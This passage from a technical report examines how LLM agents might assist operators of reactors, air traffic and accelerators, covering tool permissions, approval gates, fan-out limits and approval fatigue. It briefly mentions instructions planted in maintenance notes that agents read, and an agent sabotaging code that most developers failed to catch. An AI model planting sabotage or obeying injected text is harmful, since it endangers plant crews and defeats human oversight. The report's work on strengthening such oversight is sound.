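The rule checker is the most independent layer because its mistakes come from how people wrote the rules. But no rule can determine whether the sensor is drifting or the coolant is getting warmer. Software also has to turn each model's prose into statements the checker can look up, and if an LLM does this, it may reintroduce model errors.

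The two models' main weakness is that *Scenario 4* gives them the same plant data, while *Epistemic Independence* requires agents to receive different subsets of the available information. Model B would be a stronger check if it worked from other instruments, or from a physics calculation of the expected temperature. This would also lead to more disagreements caused only by the models' different inputs.

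Suppose each model is wrong 5% of the time, b is 0.3 and two wrong answers always match. In 1,000 recommendations, the models would both be right about 916 times, disagree 68 times and agree on a wrong answer 16 times. An answer they agree on would then be wrong 1.7% of the time, compared with 5% for one model and 0.3% for two models with independent errors. Independent errors would also produce more disagreements, 95 instead of 68, so a low rate of disagreement does not prove that the models are reliable.

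If the models agree and the rule checker finds no violation, *Scenario 4* treats the result as high confidence and sends it to the operator for approval. If they disagree, the operator sees both assessments, and the plant takes the conservative action until the operator decides. Engineers have to define that action in advance for each situation. For the temperature channel, it might be to keep treating the reading as real. An air traffic controller with two converging aircraft may not have the option of waiting. To settle the disagreement, the crew needs a comparison of the models' readings and a fresh measurement, as in other factual conflicts between agents.

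In *Scenario 4*, when the rule checker flags a statement, the software blocks it before it reaches the operator. This keeps an illegal recommendation off the screen, but the operator may then see only one model's answer and assume that both checks passed. The display should show that the software blocked something and which rule it applied. This would also let the crew notice a faulty rule.

The operator is the last check, and the evidence on whether people and models share errors is somewhat encouraging. In *Effectiveness of LLM-based Software Diversity for Reliability Improvement* (2026), programs written by people and programs written by models tended to fail on different tests, and pairing one of each improved reliability by a factor of 2 to 15, depending on the task. However, *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026), on medical diagnosis, warns that models trained on human writing may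 have absorbed the habits that mislead clinicians, such as fixing on a first impression, and says that hospitals must compare models and clinicians on the same cases. An operator who reads the agents' shared conclusion first may also be swayed by it, so where time allows, the operator could note a diagnosis before reading the agents' conclusion.

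## Tools, permissions and the step from advice to action

Once a recommendation has passed its checks, a person or a system has to carry it out. An LLM agent can affect a plant directly only through its tools. One tool reads a pump's status and another might start the pump, so designers largely determine what an agent can do when they choose its tools. The evidence on such designs comes from design studies, simulations, and demonstrations on particle accelerators, laboratory instruments and drones. None comes from a nuclear control room or live air traffic.

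### What each tool result has to show

Hildebrandt classifies tools by the authority they involve and by whether using them changes anything. Every result should carry its source, time, query and scope, so that if an agent says a valve is closed, the crew can see where the claim came from. His classes do not include control actions, which he would leave to humans. In *Strategies for Deploying AI Agents in Production at Scientific User Facilities*, Du, Yin and colleagues (2026) list what a log of control actions should record, based on agents they run on X-ray instruments at Argonne National Laboratory in Illinois.

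| Tool class | Example | Evidence the result should carry |
|---|---|---|
| Plant query | Read the pressure at pump B | Signal name, source system, time, and the age at which the reading counts as stale |
| Procedure retrieval | Find the entry conditions for a procedure | Procedure number, revision and section, with quotation kept apart from interpretation |
| Search of past events | Find earlier failures of the same kind of pump | Database, search terms, date range, and why each event is relevant |
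| Transcript | Pick out a commitment from operators' talk | Speaker, time, reliability of the transcription, and whether anyone has confirmed it |
| Shared document | Add a question to the crew's open list | Writer, earlier versions, conflicting edits, and a visible comparison with the old text |
| Control action | Start pump B | Who sent the command, its exact content, the result, and any override by an operator |

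The scope of a search is easy to overlook. If an agent searches one system and finds no active alarms, there may still be active alarms elsewhere in the plant.

Retrying a control command, unlike retrying a read, can change the equipment twice. Suppose an agent sends a command to open a valve by another 5% and gets no reply. The equipment may still have received the command, as Du and colleagues point out, and if the agent sends it again, the valve may open by 10%. The software should first check what happened to the original command. It should also rely on the official record, rather than the agent's own statement, to confirm that an operator approved something or that a task is complete.

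### Why a role name gives no authority

Hildebrandt ties authority to the source of a claim, its age, its validity and the permissions behind it. A job title supplies none of these. An agent has access to the same valves whether its prompt calls it a shift supervisor or tells it only to advise.

For that reason, Du and colleagues treat an agent as a fallible operator and do not count its instructions as a safety boundary. They want the limits set in the equipment's own software or in fixed tool code. They prefer to separate read and write access at a gateway between the agent's computer and the control system. The gateway lets the agent read a named set of signals and change only the few its task requires. A new prompt or a faulty script cannot lift that restriction.

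The agent's permissions should also depend on who is using it. In January 2026, 100 people from US Department of Energy facilities and two allied facilities met to discuss agents for scientific machines. *Agentic AI for User Facilities* (Hellert, Abramov and colleagues, 2026) reports that the participants agreed an agent should have only some of the rights of the person it works for. They also agreed that access should be read-only by default and that a human should approve any change.

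Permissions alone are not enough when there are several agents, because two authorised agents may command the same equipment at the same moment. Du and colleagues recommend a lock, as close to the hardware as possible, that agents, control screens and scripts must all obtain before acting. The lock should expire if its holder fails, and an operator should be able to take it from the holder.

Laboratories have built several versions of such boundaries. In *A hardware-safety-gated system for LLM-written native ARTIQ control code* (2026), an agent can write any program for an experiment with trapped ions (charged atoms held in place by electric fields). A gate then checks only what the program would do to the hardware. A human approves the few irreversible steps, such as switching off the field that holds the ions. On the X-ray platform in *Lightfall* (2026), the device controllers and separate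 safety systems reject an unsafe command whether it comes from a model or a person.

Limits on an agent's commands protect the equipment better than the work. *Agent-authored deposition recipes for X-ray multilayer mirrors* (2026) describes an agent that runs a machine for coating mirrors. The agent's safety layer limits what the machine can do but contains no model of the coating process, so a permitted command can still spoil the mirror. In a reactor or a chemical plant, a permitted command at the wrong moment could do far more damage.

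### An air traffic design that stops short of acting

Hildebrandt's air traffic control architecture keeps the agents away from the controls altogether. He designed it for a simulator in which several controller workstations are linked to flight simulators. In the earlier example, where an aircraft turns left to avoid weather and its path converges with another's, the process runs as follows:

1. Monitoring software detects the turn. The two aircraft are already on a watchlist.
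2. Agents assess the weather, the pilot's intent, the conflict and the likely paths. They consult a database of rules that only experts can change, including the separation standard. A second database holds the live traffic picture and earlier cases, in which controllers resolved similar conflicts by having an aircraft descend.
3. Each agent reports in a fixed format with a confidence score, a time and references to its evidence. The supervisor agent looks for contradictions, stale data, slow agents and situations outside the range for which the system has been validated. Here the reports agree, with moderate to high confidence.
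4. A component called the activation governor selects a type of response. It uses the assessment, the supervisor's confidence, the rules on who may decide what, and an estimate of the controller's workload.
5. The controller sees the conflict, the options for resolving it and the earlier cases.

The governor has four responses to choose from.

| Response | When the governor selects it |
|---|---|
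| Inform | The situation is not severe |
| Recommend | It is significant, and there is time to think |
| Recommend with urgency | It is significant, and time is short |
| Act with confirmation | It is critical and needs an immediate response, which the controller accepts with a single action |

When four to five minutes are left and the controller is moderately busy, the governor selects "recommend with urgency" and adds a visual signal. The scale has no fully automatic level because the controller remains legally responsible.

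Hildebrandt also rules out any direct command from the agents to an operational system, which seems to conflict with a response called "act with confirmation". They are compatible if accepting the proposal only prepares an instruction that the controller then transmits, but in that case the name overstates what the system does.

The governor can do harm without directly controlling anything. If it classifies a real conflict as "inform", the controller may not look at the message in time. The earlier cases can also mislead, because a descent that worked last week won't help if a third aircraft is now flying below.

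### The ten requirements

The architecture follows from ten requirements that Hildebrandt derived mainly from theories of situation awareness and automation. An AI system that supports decisions in safety-critical work should have:

1. **Real-time perception:** it takes in live data continuously.
2. **Structured comprehension:** it uses knowledge of the field to combine the data into one picture.
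3. **Projection:** it estimates what will happen and when.
4. **Temporal depth:** it can use history from the past few seconds to the past few weeks.
5. **Transparency:** operators can inspect its current state.
6. **Operator state modelling:** it estimates each operator's workload, attention and trust.
7. **Auditability:** investigators can trace every output back to its data.
8. **Governed activation:** explicit rules control the step from assessment to action.
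9. **Inter-agent coherence:** it detects and resolves conflicts between agents.
10. **Self-monitoring:** it judges its own reliability and becomes more cautious when that falls.

Hildebrandt rated three kinds of system against this list. He judged that neither a plain LLM nor one given relevant document extracts fully supports any of the ten requirements, while agents combined with a structured database of rules and events support all ten. He tested none of the three systems, and "supported" means only that such a system could meet the requirement in principle. The third design also has a component for almost every item on the list, so its perfect score isn't surprising.

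He is more cautious about the details, and describes the requirements as proposed rather than validated. Self-monitoring is the hardest to achieve, because checking whether a system's confidence is justified depends on knowing the correct answers, which is possible in a simulator but usually not in a working control room. The governor uses the same confidence estimate to choose a response, so a flaw in the estimate also affects that choice. Estimating an operator's state may require sensors on the body.

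### Three systems that can act

Other designs let agents' output reach a machine, with different safeguards in between. Osprey, a software framework from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, runs plans on particle accelerators. *Agentic AI for Safety-critical Multi-drone Systems* (Merritt, Jarabo-Peñas and colleagues, 2026) presents a system for commanding several drones. *Safe integration of Large Language Models into industrial process control* (Schall, 2026) describes a framework for chemical and similar plants.

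| System | What the LLM does | What has to happen before the machine responds | Tested on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Osprey | Writes a plan and the code to carry it out | An operator approves it, and software checks each command | Working accelerators |
| Multi-drone system | Turns an order into coordinates and a choice of drone | An operator previews and confirms the movement | Ground robots and drones |
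| Process-control framework | Observes the plant and proposes an action | Fixed software checks the proposal against plant diagrams and rules | Synthetic scenarios |

### Osprey on particle accelerators

The Advanced Light Source in California is a ring-shaped accelerator that supplies X-rays to more than 40 experimental stations. Any interruption of the beam stops work for at least half an hour, and a wrong setting can damage equipment. *Osprey* (Hellert, Montenegro and Sulc, 2025) describes an agent there that writes out a complete plan before it uses any tool. The user can approve, edit or reject each step.

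*Status of Osprey* (Hellert, Martino and colleagues) describes how the current version handles a command. Software scans the model's code for risky patterns, and an operator then approves, changes or rejects it. Next, software checks each command against a list of permitted channels and a range of permitted values. Because this check comes after the human review, it stops a dangerous value that an operator has approved by mistake. The code runs in an isolated environment with a controlled connection to the machine. *Safety Architectures for Agentic AI in High-Stakes Accelerator Control* (Hellert, 2026) adds a limit on how fast commands can follow one another.

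*Agentic Artificial Intelligence for Multistage Physics Experiments at a Large-Scale User Facility* (Hellert, Bertwistle and colleagues, 2025) describes the best-documented test. It involved the accelerator's insertion devices, which are magnets with an adjustable gap that affects the X-ray beam. The agent received a single typed request to find the largest and smallest gap of each device over three days, move the device through 30 positions and back, and measure the beam's height at each position. It found the right channels among some 10,000, retrieved the gap history, wrote the script, ran it with an operator's approval and plotted the results. The beam's height was about the same in both directions of movement, as the physicists expected.

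Preparation took a few minutes instead of several hours, which Hellert and colleagues call a gain of two orders of magnitude. The measurement still took about an hour. If preparation by hand takes four hours, the whole job shrinks from five hours to a little over one, a roughly fivefold gain. Hellert and colleagues report one successful demonstration and give no count of failed attempts, so the approach can work on a live machine, but its reliability is unknown.

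Seven US accelerator facilities have since deployed Osprey. At LCLS, an X-ray laser in California, it set up an optimisation routine that "substantially improved" pulse intensity, according to Hellert and colleagues, who give no figure. At Fermilab near Chicago, the agent compared old logbook entries with live readings, which required no permission to change anything. Within minutes it found that a past explanation of a fault did not match the machine's current configuration, and experts confirmed the finding.

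In the 2025 version, users could change the approval settings while the system was running, and the framework could run without approvals. The Advanced Light Source configured it to require approval for every change, but a plant would have to restrict who could alter that setting. The framework could also pause a plan for approval and then resume it exactly where it had stopped. By then, a value inside its fixed limits may no longer be sensible, so the plan needs the same freshness check as an agent's answer.

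### Fixed tools for a fleet of drones

Merritt and colleagues' system uses an orchestrator design with five agents and is intended for search and rescue and for monitoring sites such as power plants. When an operator orders drone 5 to the main building, for example, a coordinator agent splits up the order. A spatial agent finds the building with mapping software, and a swarm agent prepares the movement. After the operator has previewed and confirmed the movement, fixed software plans the route and flies the drone. A fourth agent writes a summary, so that the coordinator can match "it" to drone 5 if the operator next types "move it to the nearest safe landing zone".

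This division suits the technology because a language model is good at working out what "the eastern tree line" refers to but poor at steering a drone around it. The preview should also let an operator spot the wrong drone or building at a glance.

The fifth agent handles scheduled orders, such as returning all drones to base at 18:00. An approval given at noon is based on the weather and the mission at that time, so a second confirmation at 18:00 would be safer, if somebody is free to give it. Merritt and colleagues have shown the system controlling real ground robots and drones, but their position paper gives no success rates or times.

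### Checking proposals against plant diagrams

Schall keeps the LLM in a layer that can only observe the plant. Its proposals go to fixed software, which compares them with the plant's piping and instrumentation diagrams, the engineering drawings that show how vessels, pipes, valves and instruments connect. The software asks four things of each proposal:

- Does the named equipment exist?
- Can anything actually move or switch it? A flow meter is on the diagram, but nobody can close it.
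- Does the proposal agree with the position the equipment takes when it loses power?
- What would the action affect downstream?

Schall tested the framework in five synthetic scenarios, each with its own list of forbidden actions. Three were based on the Tennessee Eastman process, a simulated chemical plant that researchers have used as a standard test since 1993. In 43 proposals written for the test, the checks caught every error they were designed to find. Schall also ran the LLM 50 times. It proposed unsafe actions in 10% to 70% of runs, and the checks caught all of those in the categories they covered.

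The 10% to 70% figure is a strong reason not to connect such a model straight to the valves. The perfect score is less impressive than it looks because it counts only missed errors, so a checker that rejected everything would also earn it. The score also depends on the diagrams being right. *AI for Control Systems*, from the German accelerator laboratory DESY, reports on a field study across 13 industries in which practitioners often described their documentation as outdated or incomplete. In one case, a cable was cut and the backup line turned out to have the wrong capacity, which caused a two-day outage. DESY wants to run each proposal in a simulation before an operator sees it, though its prototypes so far only write analysis code and data models.

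An LLM checker needs no diagrams or written rules, but in Nguyen's experiments in *VerAct* it lowered performance by 41%, mostly because the models confused the order of events or made arithmetic errors. When fixed logic did the checking instead, agents broke no safety constraint in 28,080 episodes and completed the task in 80.1% of them. This safety result covers only the constraints that somebody had written down. The episodes in which agents didn't complete the task also matter, because a plant in trouble may get worse if nothing is done.

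A command can also pass every check on the equipment and still make the situation worse. *OperAItor* (2026) therefore compares five ways of checking an agent's proposals on a simulated chemical process:

- confirming only that the control system can execute the command
- asking a second LLM
- predicting the effect with a simulation of the plant
- applying fixed rules
- applying fixed rules and also projecting the consequences

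*Large reasoning models for abnormal situation management in safety-critical industrial processes* (2026) includes scenarios in which the agent's best choice is not to intervene in the plant.

Designers also have to decide what happens when an agent's proposal is rejected. In *Safety-Gated Agentic Supervisory Control on a Coupled Distillation Benchmark* (2026), the agent for a simulated distillation column can revise its proposal a limited number of times. *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents* (2026) describes a system that passes control to a fallback engineers designed in advance. A plant with little time left would need such a fallback even if its agent could revise proposals.

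### Read-only access and its price

For many safety-critical uses, Hildebrandt thinks the most defensible starting point is to give agents read-only access and let only humans issue commands. A person then has to act on an agent's wrong answer before it can do damage. Engineers do not have to foresee every harmful command an agent might issue, and agents cannot send conflicting commands to the same valve. The Fermilab case suggests that this arrangement keeps much of the benefit of using agents.

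Read-only access doesn't protect the agent's input, however. The tutorial on fault-tolerant control warns that somebody could plant instructions in text that the agent reads, such as a maintenance note. An agent with read-only access could not open a valve, but it might recommend opening one.

Waiting for a human adds delay, which is the usual objection to it, but the agents can add more. In the air traffic example, if the four assessing agents and the supervisor run one after another and each takes 8 seconds, the assessment takes 40 seconds. An aircraft flying at 450 knots covers 5 nautical miles in that time. If the controller then needs 20 seconds to read and accept the advice, the total is a minute, and letting the agents act alone would save only those 20 seconds.

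Hildebrandt proposes that the system switch to faster methods when time runs short, such as prepared responses, shorter reasoning or limits calculated in advance. Plants already use automatic protection for events that unfold in a second or two. In the Tennessee Eastman simulation, the plant shuts down automatically when the reactor reaches 175°C. Write access for an LLM agent would therefore help mainly with a narrow band of problems that are too complicated for a fixed rule and too fast for a person, but slow enough for the model. A plant with many such problems could let an agent make small, reversible adjustments within limits that operators approved in advance.

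### Advice as a form of power

An agent without control tools still affects the plant if operators follow its advice. Suppose operators working alone make the wrong decision in 5% of cases. With correct advice this falls to 1%, but with wrong advice it rises to 60%, because people tend to accept what the agent recommends. If the agent is wrong in a fraction a of cases, the operators' overall error rate is

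0.60a + 0.01(1 − a)

This is below 5% only if a is less than about 6.8%. An agent that is wrong in one case out of ten would make the operators perform worse, even though it cannot operate the controls. The numbers are invented, but research that Hildebrandt cites from human reliability analysis also suggests that such a threshold exists.

The way the advice appears on the screen can raise the 60%. A flashing proposal that the controller can accept with one click leaves little room for judgement, and an operator who has already approved a hundred proposals in a shift may hardly read the next one. "Act with confirmation" then differs from automatic control mostly in legal responsibility. The log should therefore record the advice as carefully as the command that followed. Otherwise, an investigator who finds only that an operator closed a valve would call it human error and leave the agent's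 mistake uncorrected.

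## How much agent activity a human operator can supervise

An operator who hardly reads the hundredth proposal of a shift is a weak safeguard, so designers need a rough estimate of how many agents one person can supervise. The estimates below come from research on robots and drones. The experiments with LLM agents involved programmers and technology workers, and most of the remedies are proposals that nobody has tried in a control room.

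### The fan-out estimate

Robot researchers call the number of robots that one person can handle at once the fan-out. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, derive it from two times. Neglect time (NT) is how long a robot can work unattended before its performance drops below an acceptable level. Interaction time (IT) is how long the person then needs to get it working properly again. While one robot runs alone, the person has time to attend to NT / IT others, so the fan-out is

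FO = NT / IT + 1

A car needs constant steering, so its neglect time is close to zero and one person cannot drive two at once. A factory robot that runs for months after a day of setup has a very high fan-out.

Suppose an LLM agent can monitor one part of a plant for five minutes before it needs a minute of an operator's time to answer a question or check a finding. The fan-out formula gives 5 / 1 + 1 = 6 agents per operator, but six agents would occupy the operator completely, since each needs one minute in every six. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, cite several studies in which people performed significantly worse once they were busy more than 70% of the time. Staying within that limit reduces the number of agents to four. A unit supervisor must also run a reactor, and if they could spare a fifth of the shift for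 agents, they could handle only one.

The formula tends to overestimate how much an operator can supervise. In *Fan-out*, Olsen and Wood first measured neglect time by letting simulated robots run until they got stuck. Real users stepped in much earlier, because they saw a robot heading for a dead end or did not trust it to get around an obstacle. Olsen and Wood therefore replaced neglect time with the time a robot actually stayed active between commands. They also noted that interaction includes choosing which robot to help and remembering what it was doing, both of which take longer as the number of robots grows.

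Perkins, Johnson and colleagues (2025), in *Fan-Out Revisited*, distinguish the time a robot can manage alone from the time its user believes it can. In their experiment, the two most common models of fan-out, the number of robots one person can handle, both gave estimates that were too high. Their new model predicts that fan-out falls further below its upper limit as the user's estimate of the robot's ability becomes less accurate. An LLM agent's fluent errors may make its ability especially hard to judge.

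### Waiting for someone to notice

A robot that needs help may have to wait because the operator is busy with another one or has not noticed the problem. Cummings and Mitchell add this waiting time (WT) to the formula:

FO = NT / (IT + WT) + 1

If an agent in the example waits 30 seconds for its turn and another 90 seconds because nobody has noticed its message, the fan-out falls from 6 to 5 / (1 + 2) + 1 ≈ 2.7.

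To measure such delays, Cummings and Mitchell had 12 people supervise four simulated drones on a mission against air defences. Each person did one half-hour session with 7 changes of plan and one with 13. In the busier session, including waiting times lowered the predicted fan-out by 36% to 67%, depending on how much the software helped. Waits in the queue averaged 35 seconds, while waits caused by the operator not noticing a problem averaged 264 seconds. Making a request easier to notice may therefore help more than making it quicker to answer.

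Even in the most automated version, where the drones armed and fired by themselves unless the operator vetoed the action within 30 seconds, the predicted fan-out fell by 36%. Operators struggled most with a version that warned of busy periods and recommended schedule changes. They became so absorbed in improving the schedule that they overlooked drones that needed help. Only three people used each version, so the ranking is uncertain, but an advisory agent could distract a reactor crew in the same way.

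### Why conversing agents strain the formula

The fan-out formula treats robots as similar and independent. In a shared room, however, a message from one agent can give another agent a new question for the operator, so every agent's neglect time shrinks as the group grows. Suppose that each agent needs the operator once every five minutes on its own account, plus once every 20 minutes for each other agent in the room. With n agents, the neglect time in minutes is

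NT = 1 / (0.2 + 0.05(n − 1))

With one-minute interactions, the operator reaches the limit when n = NT + 1, which gives n ≈ 3.9. Conversation alone reduces the fan-out from six to about four, before counting any waiting time. The rates are invented, but the effect occurs whenever agents create work for one another.

Neglect time is also harder to observe in an LLM agent. Olsen and Wood's simplest robots stopped moving when they met an obstacle, so anyone could see that they needed help. An agent relying on an outdated pump reading keeps writing as before, so its operator may not notice that it needs help.

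The formula is too pessimistic in one respect, because it counts a coordinator's briefing on five agents as five interactions when it can be one. But the operator then depends on the briefing, since reading the original messages is hardly possible. *ParallelPilot* (Long, Shi et al., 2026) cites measurements in which coding agents produced 34 to 47 tokens a second, while an average adult reads about 5. A single agent that writes without pause is therefore six to nine times as fast as its reader.

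### Confident people who miss errors

Fan-out also rests on the assumption that an interaction corrects whatever is wrong. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, tested this with 36 people who knew Python. Each completed six short tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, visibly failed the supplied tests in two, and had a silent defect in the other two, meaning it passed those tests but broke a less obvious requirement. The instructions warned that the tests covered only basic functions.

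Participants fixed 28 of 71 silent defects. In 34 of the 43 tasks where they missed one, or 79%, they rated their confidence in the finished code at 4 or 5 out of 5. Nearly all had done some checking:

| Stage | Tasks that reached it, out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Any check beyond the required tests | 65 |
| A check aimed at a risk in this particular task | 40 |
| A result that exposed the defect | 35 |
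| The participant recognised the defect | 30 |
| The participant fixed it | 26, plus 2 through other checks |

In one task, the agent had to add up a customer's charges and subtract refunds, but its code ignored the refunds. Rerunning the supplied example could not reveal the error, while entering a charge and an equal refund would have revealed it immediately. The largest drop in the table is between checking something and checking the right thing. An operator who asks an agent "are you sure?" is making a general check, like rerunning the example, while one who reads a second pressure gauge is making a specific check.

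Participants caught 12 of the 24 silent defects that came right after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct result came in between. The second figure comes from just six people, so it is weak evidence. If the pattern holds, a mostly reliable agent would be hard to supervise, because its last few answers will usually have been right.

A better display might help people see what they need to check. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, ran three studies, each with 12 people and an agent that uses a web browser. The existing display listed every step the agent took, and participants found it long and repetitive. When the task was to calculate how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes, participants and the agent together got it wrong in 10 of 12 attempts. In another task, a participant read in the log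 that the agent had put three items in a shopping cart and believed it, although the cart contained two.

The researchers then built a display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants found errors faster, by about 0.65 standard deviations, but their accuracy hardly changed (0.18 standard deviations). When they missed an error, they were 0.85 standard deviations more confident in the wrong answer than users of the old display. The study had only 12 participants, so a modest gain in accuracy could have gone undetected.

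### Several agents at the same time

Long and colleagues interviewed 14 developers who regularly run several coding agents at once. Most ran between two and four, and eight usually ran three. The researchers then built ParallelPilot, which helps a developer divide up the work, records each agent's activity and shows on one screen which agents are waiting for a person.

Sixteen developers used ParallelPilot for one 20-minute set of programming jobs and their ordinary tools for another. With ParallelPilot they finished 63% more jobs per minute, and the average peak number of agents rose from 2.31 to 3.25. They said keeping track took less effort, but they did not report significantly more control or more success in redirecting an agent that had gone wrong. The experiment left out code review, so the 63% gain measures how quickly people can direct agents and is little evidence of how well they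 can check the results.

For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers, 12 of them at Microsoft, where the researchers also work. The developers supervised agents by setting limits beforehand, working out a plan with the agent, watching it work and reviewing the result. They also took shortcuts, such as treating passed tests as proof that the code was correct, even though code with silent defects can pass tests. Interviews cannot show how many mistakes got through. A control room would have to rely more on limits and planning than a software team does, because a later review cannot undo the effects of wrongly opening a valve.

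None of these people were clinicians, air traffic controllers or plant operators. Licensed operators know their plant far better than a volunteer knows an unfamiliar piece of code, and their procedures often require a second person to check. One participant in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment said the tasks felt low-stakes, so more effort seemed unnecessary. On the other hand, programmers can rerun a test as often as they like while nothing changes, which a crew handling a plant transient cannot do. The percentages could therefore understate or overstate how well operators would perform in a control room.

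### Approval fatigue and over-reliance

Many designs include an approval gate, where a human decides whether an agent's proposed action goes ahead. Approval fatigue sets in when people face so many requests that they stop paying attention to what they approve. Over-reliance, which is accepting a wrong answer without checking it adequately, can happen even with the first request of the day. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, list several habits of mind that lead to over-reliance. People tend to accept a machine's suggestion even when it is wrong, and they agree with it more readily if they see it before forming their own view.

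Operator fatigue and excessive trust need different remedies. Fewer requests should reduce fatigue, but they won't help a rested operator who trusts the agent too much. More warnings may not help either. Long and colleagues cite a study of more than 100 developers in which 94% failed to detect sabotage that an agent had put into their code. Even when a monitoring program warned them, 56% accepted the malicious code. Operators might also disregard correct objections from an adversarial reviewer in a shared room.

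Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, uses a model to show how asking for more approvals can lower safety. The reviewer in the model catches every dangerous action up to the C-th request and then becomes less reliable. At request number k, the chance of catching a dangerous action is

r(k) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, k − C))

With C = 25, the reviewer is certain to catch a dangerous action at the 25th request, has a 50% chance at the 50th and a 20% chance from the 65th onwards. Turan applied this model to 125 actions of the kind coding agents take, such as deleting files. Software scored the risk of each action, using fixed rules for clear cases and an LLM for the rest, then sent the riskier actions to the reviewer and let the others through.

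| Requests before fatigue begins (C) | Safest share to send to the reviewer | Dangerous actions missed at that share | Dangerous actions missed if the reviewer gets everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Turan's result comes from a simulation, not an experiment on people. Turan chose the fatigue curve and says the result follows from it. The curve includes no recovery after a break, and the simulated reviewer makes no errors at the start. The miss rates are high partly because most of the actions were deliberately hard to classify.

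In the model, sending fewer requests improves safety when the software leaves out actions it has correctly recognised as harmless, because the reviewer stays fresh for the rest. Leaving out requests at random would let more dangerous actions through, since even the most tired reviewer catches a fifth of them. A plant could exempt small, reversible adjustments that engineers have approved in advance, but it shouldn't cut requests simply because operators complain about the number.

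Mitchell and colleagues collect other remedies. Software can present related actions as one batch, so that reviewers judge a whole change at once. Managers can schedule breaks, rotate people between tasks and drop targets that reward quick approval. Reviewers can record their own decision before they see the agent's. Organisations can also watch for falling review times, though the researchers acknowledge that this is workplace surveillance and that people may learn to satisfy the measure.

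Another suggestion is to plant known errors in agents' output and see whether the reviewer catches them. This would be reckless in a live control room, where an operator might act on a false pump status, but it would suit a training simulator.

### Catching up and pausing the room

An operator returning from other work also has to find out what the agents have been doing. If eight agents together write 3,200 tokens a minute, as in the earlier example, an operator who is away for 15 minutes returns to 48,000 unread tokens. That is roughly 36,000 words, or nearly two and a half hours of reading. Hildebrandt argues that an operator who gets only a transcript cannot really supervise, and he proposes functions for catching up. The examples below continue the case of pump B, which tripped at 10:04. The examples and the weak points are this report's illustrations, not Hildebrandt's.

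| Function | What it gives the operator | Example | Weak point |
|---|---|---|---|
| What-changed query | Changes since a chosen time | "Since 10:00: pump B tripped at 10:04" | It may leave out a change that seemed minor |
| Decision log | Decisions that people have made | "10:12, unit supervisor: keep pump A at its present flow" | An agent may record a passing remark as a decision |
| Open-question list | What nobody has settled yet | "Can pump B restart?" | The list may grow until nobody reads it |
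| Visible disagreement | Conflicting claims with their evidence | "Procedure agent: B available, read at 10:02. Alarm agent: B tripped, logged at 10:04" | Trivial disputes may hide a serious one |
| Room pause | Time to inspect the evidence while the agents stop | The operator asks which advice relied on pump B | The plant keeps running |

Ordinary software can use alarm and command logs to compile part of this, such as a list of every pump whose status has changed since 10:00. An LLM is more useful for questions such as which advice depended on pump B. If people enter or confirm their own decisions, the log will also separate those decisions from what agents have inferred.

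Some evidence from failed runs supports showing disagreement to operators. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) examined the records of 95 failures by teams of agents, using an LLM to annotate them. In 72% of the failures, something in the record contradicted the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. A person who saw the contradiction might have stepped in during those runs, which number about 60. The sample contains no successful runs, however, so it cannot show how often displaying contradictions would raise a false alarm.

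Holding replies in a queue does not stop the agents. Hildebrandt also wants the operator to be able to freeze them, look at their evidence, ask for a summary and then restart the room by giving one agent the next turn. He describes this room pause as an aid to thinking as well as an emergency stop. Without it, an operator may have to keep reading agents' messages to avoid falling behind.

The pause needs limits. If alarms arrive at random, averaging one a minute, at least one has a 95% chance of arriving during a three-minute pause. Each agent therefore needs a new context snapshot before it speaks again, and the plant's ordinary alarms must stay on during the pause. Somebody also has to remember to end the pause, so the display should show how long it has lasted.

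All these functions should shorten interactions, and by the fan-out formula an operator could then supervise more agents. Shorter interactions would be a poor reason to add agents, however. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' display saved time without a clear gain in accuracy, and a good catch-up summary could do the same. It would be better for the operator to use the saved time to check one important claim against an instrument.

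### Do agents push people out of the loop?

Laws and company policies often rely on a "human in the loop" to catch an AI system's mistakes. Mitchell and colleagues argue that working with agents weakens the abilities this person needs. Agents produce more than anyone can follow, so users approve requests without studying them. Users also lose practice, one of the ironies of automation, and become worse at spotting mistakes. Developers may then train new agents on users' approvals. If tired people approve confident, easily skimmed plans, the new agents will produce more of them.

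The studies of programmers support the claim that people miss errors while feeling confident, but the evidence for a lasting loss of skill comes largely from other uses of AI and automation, including an experiment on essay writing, and from people's accounts of their own experience. The training loop is a plausible risk, but the paper does not demonstrate it. The paper is also not independent of the interview study, because Passi co-wrote both.

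Mitchell and colleagues answer three objections. The first is that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns a page for the user to judge, while an agent partway through a plan asks permission to act, and that agents are changing faster than people can adjust. Dissanayake and colleagues' results give the objection some support. Participants fixed 28% of silent defects in the first round and 51% in the second, after seeing how their earlier solutions had performed. However, their confidence barely changed, and operators seldom get such prompt feedback, although a simulator could supply it.

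The second objection is that better displays and explanations will solve the problem. The researchers partly agree, but they point out that a tired person may not read an explanation and that a wrong one can mislead. Better displays also can't shorten a shift or stop a manager from rewarding speed. The experimental results support the researchers' view, since neither new interface clearly improved people's ability to catch or correct an agent's errors.

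The third objection is that agents will eventually become so well aligned with human intentions that nobody will need to supervise them. Mitchell and colleagues reply that nobody has yet demonstrated the advances this would require, and that training on users' approval cannot produce such alignment if users approve carelessly. Better agents would still make a plant safer even if supervision got worse. Suppose an agent is wrong in 5% of cases and its operator misses 40% of the errors, so 2% of all cases are unnoticed errors. If a better agent is wrong in only 1% of cases and the operator, now less watchful, misses 80% of the errors, the figure falls to 0.8%. But a plant that counted on the operator as an independent safeguard would then have much less protection than was assumed in its safety analysis, because the operator would catch only one error in five.

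## Testing and approving such a system before use

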